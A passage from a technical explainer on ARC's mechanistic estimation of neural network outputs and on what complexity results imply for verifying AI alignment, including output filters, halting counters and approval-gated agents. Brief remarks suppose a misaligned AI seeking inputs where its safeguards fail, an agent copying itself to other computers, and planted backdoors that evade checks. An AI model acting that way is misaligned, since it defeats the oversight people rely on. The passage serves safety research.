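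(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)].

The estimator G may take at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times. It must be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the expected output. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, called the context, which is random and which π cannot depend on. The requirement becomes

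E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For a chatbot, c could be the system prompt and x the user's message. Even a context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, so π has no room to list the answer for each. The estimate only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a particular context might contain an arbitrary computer program, and π would contain no information about how that program behaves.

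The principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Without this condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle on average. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives a working rule that an estimator should never assume behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has seen. Suppose π suggests that the average output is 0, but the estimator tries 100 of the 2^n inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2^n because it has no structural reason to think the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation for this exists, but the estimator can't answer 1 without that explanation.

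ARC supports the principle by arguing that any surprising average has either a cause that π can describe or few enough relevant cases to check. For example, treating the two brackets in the circuit "(x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3)" as independent gives a probability of 1/16. The true value is 1/8 because both brackets contain x2, and a short explanation can include this fact.

Other circuits may have no such cause. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect the output, which happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. Given an explanation that identifies those ten bits, the estimator tries every setting of them. If it has time for only 512, it assumes that half of the remaining settings give 1. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because the advantage can be this small, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimators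 can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

An explanation is of little use if it can't be found, so under a second version of the principle, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm, at most a constant factor slower, that builds π while the network trains. The estimate must be accurate on average over both training runs and contexts.

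Winer gives another reason to observe training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no fast algorithm can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, a fast algorithm could learn no more from the finished weights than from running the network.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which include the ReLU networks used in the hardness proofs. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The method describes the distribution of the values in each layer and uses that description to calculate the next layer's, without running the network on particular inputs.

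The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the distribution of the values is from normal.

Take one ReLU neuron whose input Z is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and g is its density, then

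E[ReLU(Z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ)

E[ReLU(Z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσg(μ/σ).

For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean output is g(0), or about 0.399. The mean square is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

If the inputs to two such neurons are correlated, the method estimates the covariance of their outputs by multiplying the input covariance by the average slope of each ReLU, which is the probability that its input is positive. This probability is 1/2 for both neurons, so an input covariance of 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.15, compared with the exact value of 0.180. The approximation improves as covariances shrink, and in a random network with n neurons per layer they are typically about 1/√n.

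Suppose that a neuron in the next layer adds the outputs of two independent neurons of this kind and applies a ReLU to the sum. The sum has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682. If we treat it as normally distributed, the first formula gives a mean output of 0.871. But the sum is never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing and the true mean is 0.798. The estimate is too high because the normal distribution puts about 17% of its probability below zero.

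The third-order cumulant κ₃ of the sum, which is 0.653, can correct part of this error. The correction is κ₃/6 times the third derivative of the first formula with respect to μ:

(0.653/6) × (−μ/σ³) × g(μ/σ) ≈ −0.039.

This lowers the estimate to 0.833 and removes about half the error. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of values instead of two, so its input is much closer to a normal distribution and the corrections are smaller.

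The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. With K = 2, the method stores about n² covariances for each layer of n neurons, and with K = 3, about n³ third-order cumulants. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that for random networks the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^K. To achieve this, the method has to separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as variances, because these do not shrink as the network gets wider. When the researchers left this step out, the error stopped falling with width. They also found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants, which makes the method faster by a factor of about n when K is at least 3.

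### Random networks

The main theorem of Wu and colleagues concerns networks whose weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 2/n, as they often are before training. For a fixed number of layers, the method achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²). Sampling takes O(n²/ε²) because each of its 1/ε² runs multiplies by n × n weight matrices.

The theorem has several conditions:

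- The permitted error ε² has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The function applied in each layer has to be a polynomial. This excludes ReLU, though the researchers believe they could extend the proof.
- The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network may be worse.

Their experiments did use ReLU networks. They compared the estimates with averages over 2^34 samples (about 17 billion) and measured cost by the number of arithmetic operations. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were mostly 10 to 100 times as efficient, and more than 100 times in some cases.

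The advantage is smaller in practice than these figures suggest. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its programs often take longer to run than sampling does, because they are not optimised for the hardware.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. In networks with four hidden layers of width 256, they replaced the last layer's ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, and set K to 3. The method used about as many operations as 5,695 random samples. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its relative error was below 30%. Matching that by sampling would take about 6 million samples.

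Fitting a normal distribution to sampled values of the last neuron's input was less accurate, mainly because it ignored the third- and higher-order cumulants. For probabilities below about two in 100 million, no method did much better than guessing zero.

### Deeper networks

Errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. For K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. With eight hidden layers of width 256, the method did worse than sampling at K = 4.

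In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd started a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 to find better algorithms for estimating the average outputs of random ReLU networks. Contestants receive the networks' weights and a fixed computing budget, and they may use any method, including sampling.

The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and the second, which has a deadline of 17 October 2026, uses 16 layers of width 1,024 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). If the conjecture is right, the error for K = 3 is 512 times smaller in the second phase than in the first, because the networks are wider and shallower.

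Sampling did well in the first phase. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entry that tracked the full covariance matrix did 340 times worse than sampling with the same budget. Another contestant, in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, got better results from improving the samples than from refining the analytic approximation. This entry paired each random input with its negative, then adjusted the inputs to make their covariances exactly right. The adjustment alone cut the mean squared error by a factor of 2.1 and took hardly any computation. Matching plain random sampling is therefore a fairly low standard, at least for random networks.

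### Matching sampling and #P-hardness

The principle does not conflict with the #P-hardness of exact counting, because it requires only additive accuracy and allows as much time as sampling takes. Sampling accurately enough to get an exact count would take longer than trying every input.

ARC also reports a mechanistic algorithm that matches sampling for formulas with a fixed number of randomly chosen literals per clause. This does not contradict the hardness of #SAT either, because the algorithm only has to be accurate on average over random formulas.

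*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero already meets such a requirement for very rare events. In the example with three conditions, that guess is wrong by only 10^−18, while the requirement allows a typical error of 10^−12 for a budget of a million runs. Estimating the probability to within a factor of ten is a much stronger goal. ARC hopes to achieve it for structured networks, but the principle does not guarantee it.

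Estimating how often a network violates its specification to within a constant factor, from its weights alone, is NP-hard if the method must work for every network. An explanation of the network could help by supplying information that is hard to compute, and ARC does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. If every network had a short, quickly checkable explanation that proved its violation rate to within a constant factor, then every network without violations would have a short proof that it has none. NP would then equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

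Even for additive accuracy, the principle is a conjecture. P = BPP would also imply deterministic estimates, but here the estimator receives an explanation of each network and can be at most a constant factor slower than sampling. ARC believes that a suitable explanation always exists because it holds that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

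### Trained networks

In a trained network, high-order cumulants can matter more than low-order ones. Suppose 20 neurons each output 1 or −1, and after training their product is always 1 but any 19 of them are independent. Every mean and covariance is then zero, as if all 20 were independent. The dependence appears only in a cumulant that involves all 20 neurons, and a network with n neurons per layer has about n^20 cumulants of that order. If a violation depends on the product, an estimate based on cumulants of the first three orders will be wrong.

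ARC hopes that an explanation built up during training could be used to choose which of these cumulants to track. Another idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution and modify the method, which might then work. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights stays random and training changes only the second.

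Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated expected difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with random samples, possibly because the method's guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights.

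Real inputs are a further difficulty because nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages that users send to a chatbot. Winer thinks it is acceptable to learn this distribution from samples because the world, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look safe. He adds that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a limited explanation must focus on the most important parts of a model's behaviour, and that nobody knows how to choose them. A later reply from ARC's side says the plan has become more concrete. It now involves a family of estimators with different computing budgets, which seems to make this choice unnecessary.

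## What hardness results imply for verifying alignment

An AI system is aligned if it acts as people intend it to. Several recent papers argue that nobody can certify a system as aligned, because checking its behaviour is computationally hard or undecidable. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that after proving Rice's theorem, lecturers should discuss what it means for verifying "aligned" AI, whose guarantees "can never be total".

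The theorems rule out a method that quickly gives the right answer for every system. They imply much less about checking one particular system when a small chance of error is acceptable.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as never giving out an account number. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines.

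The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program ever gives out an account number. To find out whether a program A stops, we write a new program that ignores its input, runs A without showing its output, and then gives out an account number. The new program gives out the number exactly when A stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

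Accepting approximate answers does not help. The new program's violation rate is 1 if A stops and 0 if it does not, so even an estimate within 0.4 of the true rate would reveal whether A stops. Random sampling fails because, however long a tester has waited for a reply, the tester still does not know whether one will come.

A limit on running time or memory removes the undecidability. If every reply must end within a million steps, the tester can run the program for a million steps and check the result. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

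A decidable question can still be impractical to answer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that one can check a network with L input bits by trying all 2^L inputs, but that this quickly becomes infeasible as L grows. Chess is also finite, but nobody could search all of its roughly 10^44 positions.

### Three preprints on alignment

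In the preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that even if people agreed on a precise specification, nobody could guarantee in general that a complex system meets it in open-ended use. Großmann proves no new theorem, but draws on the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues, the EXPSPACE result for transformers, and two other preprints that apply complexity theory directly to alignment, Yao (2025) and Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026).

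Agarwal calls a verifier sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time.

| Preprint | Formal claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | Deciding whether a system's error rate is at most ε is coNP-complete | The system can compute any Boolean formula on its m input bits, and ε is below 2^−m |
| Agarwal | No verifier is sound, complete and tractable | Networks can express arbitrary computations, and for any finite set of tests, an aligned and a misaligned system can give the same results |
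| Großmann | No general method can guarantee alignment in open-ended use | A general guarantee has to cover the worst case |

Agarwal uses Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out unlimited computations, but acknowledges that it does not apply to deployed language models, whose context windows and numerical precision are finite. For these, the argument relies on NP-hardness.

### A tolerance too small for a single violation

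Yao's proof turns a Boolean formula into a system that acts safely on an input exactly when that input, read as a truth assignment, makes the formula true. The system is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete to decide. The proof therefore addresses whether every behaviour complies, a question already known to be hard.

The extension adds a tolerance ε for the share of the 2^m possible inputs on which the system acts unsafely. This share is the system's violation rate if all inputs are equally likely. The proof requires ε to be smaller than 2^−m, but a single unsafe input makes the share 2^−m. The tolerance therefore allows no violations, and the problem is the same as without it.

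Yao nevertheless applies the result to safety standards such as one failure in a billion. That figure is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million possible inputs, so a tester could try them all. With more input bits, a rate of one in a billion allows some violations, so the proof no longer applies. A single unsafe input then doesn't show that the rate is too high, which undermines the claim that the problem is in coNP.

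Deciding whether the rate is no more than one in a billion is still hard, because the true rate may be very close to that threshold. Random sampling works if the tester leaves a margin. Distinguishing a rate of one in a billion from two in a billion, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, takes about 16 billion runs. That is a large number, but it does not depend on m, and Yao's result does not rule out such a test.

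### Two systems that differ on 2% of inputs

Agarwal illustrates the problem with a simple system that receives a number x between 0 and 1. The system should always output 1, but does so only if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ. It therefore complies on a fraction 1 − θ of its inputs and counts as aligned if this fraction is at least 95%.

A system with θ = 0.04 complies on 96% of inputs and one with θ = 0.06 on 94%. They behave differently only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. If a tester tries no input in this range, the two systems look identical, so the tester has to certify both or reject both, and will be wrong about one of them either way.

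Random testing easily separates these two systems. Each random input has a 2% chance of falling in the range, so 149 inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A tester who knows the 95% requirement needs only one input, x = 0.05, since one system outputs 1 there and the other outputs 0. Agarwal also proves that any fixed list of n inputs leaves some aligned systems uncertified, but in that proof the required percentage is set after the tester has chosen the inputs.

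The argument also assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs, but a verifier that reads the weights can prove facts about infinitely many inputs at once. Deciding whether a ReLU network has any violating input is in NP, so if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could use the weights to check all inputs. Agarwal's claim that the limits of testing would remain even if P equalled NP therefore does not extend to this kind of verification.

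Agarwal tested what can be proved by reading the weights of a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval arithmetic proved this for a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but not for the whole region. Agarwal treats this failure as confirmation that complete verification is impossible. However, the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the requirement may not hold everywhere in the region. Splitting the region into smaller boxes, as Boetius and colleagues do, would probably show whether it holds for such a small network.

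The NP-hardness half of the argument has a different gap, because Agarwal's definition of alignment can tolerate some violations but the proof uses a requirement that must hold on every input. Agarwal accepts that statistical tests are possible but classes them as methods that give up soundness, since they sometimes certify a misaligned system. On this reading, the theorem does not rule out a test that makes this mistake once in a million times.

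### Worst inputs and worst models

Großmann concedes that the hardness results concern the worst case and do not make every system hard to verify, but argues that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. This argument conflates worst-case inputs with worst-case models. A guarantee for one model has to cover that model's worst inputs, but it does not have to cover the worst models anyone could build, which the hardness proofs rely on.

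Researchers have computed exact violation rates for several ACAS Xu networks, even though counting violations is #P-complete in general. Nobody has shown that trained language models are easy to verify, and the searches that work on these small networks do not scale to them. However, no theorem shows that future methods will also fail to scale.

### Catastrophic failures and chosen inputs

The case for pessimism is stronger when a single failure would be a catastrophe. An estimate within 0.01 of the true violation rate is then too imprecise, because a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would still fail about every 12 days. Großmann adds that one failure can spread, for instance if an agent copies itself to other computers.

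The relevant hardness result, which is not in the table, is that estimating a violation rate to within a constant factor is NP-hard. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could estimate any violation rate from the weights, however small. Without such an algorithm, testers have to draw billions of samples or use methods that depend on knowing something about the model.

A violation rate also means little if someone chooses the inputs. Yao argues that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for situations in which its safeguards fail, so its developers should plan for the worst case. They then have to determine whether any violation exists, and tolerating a few violations does not make this easier.

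The same hardness also limits attackers. Someone who could quickly find a violating input for every model that has one could also solve SAT quickly. A violation that nobody can find does little harm unless it occurs by chance. But an attacker needs to find only one violation, while a verifier must rule out all of them, and the attacker may have more time or better methods. Cryptographic constructions, some of which Großmann cites, also show that efficient checks can miss harmful behaviour planted in a model.

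### A system that keeps changing

A certificate for one fixed system may not be enough if the system can rewrite itself. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that the safety of a single finite system is decidable, but shows that the question becomes undecidable again for all finite systems together.

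A question can be decidable for each fixed amount of memory but undecidable across all amounts, as the halting problem shows. For any fixed amount, one can decide whether a program halts within it. A program halts exactly when it halts within some finite amount of memory, so deciding whether it runs forever or runs out of space at every amount would solve the halting problem. A developer who deploys one configuration does not need an answer for every amount of memory.

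Self-modification makes it important to know whether safety can be decided for programs in general, because each update produces a new system. Gumbau Mezquita considers update rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under certain further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will leave its safety unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate.

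This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the document agent may rewrite all of its code except a small program that blocks every send until approval arrives. The rule then holds however the agent changes its behaviour, as long as every send has to pass through that program. The theorem does not cover this case, because no permitted update can turn a safe agent into an unsafe one. The agent can no longer change the blocking program, which Gumbau Mezquita would count as a loss of generality.

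### Building systems that can be verified

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can check every program, but Melo and colleagues conclude that developers can choose to build only programs they know how to check. Developers can start from a finite set of components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can still build infinitely many systems this way.

One simple design adds a filter that tests each of the model's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with a fixed output known to pass. The complete system then meets the specification on every input, whatever the model does, and nobody has to analyse the model's weights.

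For the bank's coin-tossing assistant, a transfer to a member of staff without account details is always acceptable, so the filter can use it as the replacement. This raises the assistant's satisfying fraction from one half to 1. But if half of the customers have passed the identity check, it also raises the share of customers transferred from one half to seven eighths. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter takes extra computing time and can make a system less accurate.

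The filter works only if the model always produces an output. A network with a fixed number of layers does, but an agent that calls a language model in a loop may never finish. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a step counter or another mechanism that forces the agent into a final state. The agent then can't work on a task for longer than the limit allows. The journal version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but it doesn't make alignment quick to check.

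The larger loss of generality comes from the specification. A filter needs a quick test for every output, and broad requirements such as "no reader will ever come to harm" have no such test. A test that checks outputs one at a time can also miss a sequence that is harmful even though each output in it is acceptable. Agarwal expects exact verification to be practical mainly for components with limited inputs, such as embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers.

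Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme from 2024, aims to cover broader requirements by combining a specification and a verifier with a world model, which predicts the effects of a system's actions. Großmann objects that the resulting guarantees are only as good as the world model, and that assuming an accurate model is a strong assumption in open and changing environments. A chatbot's world model would have to predict what millions of readers do with the chatbot's replies.
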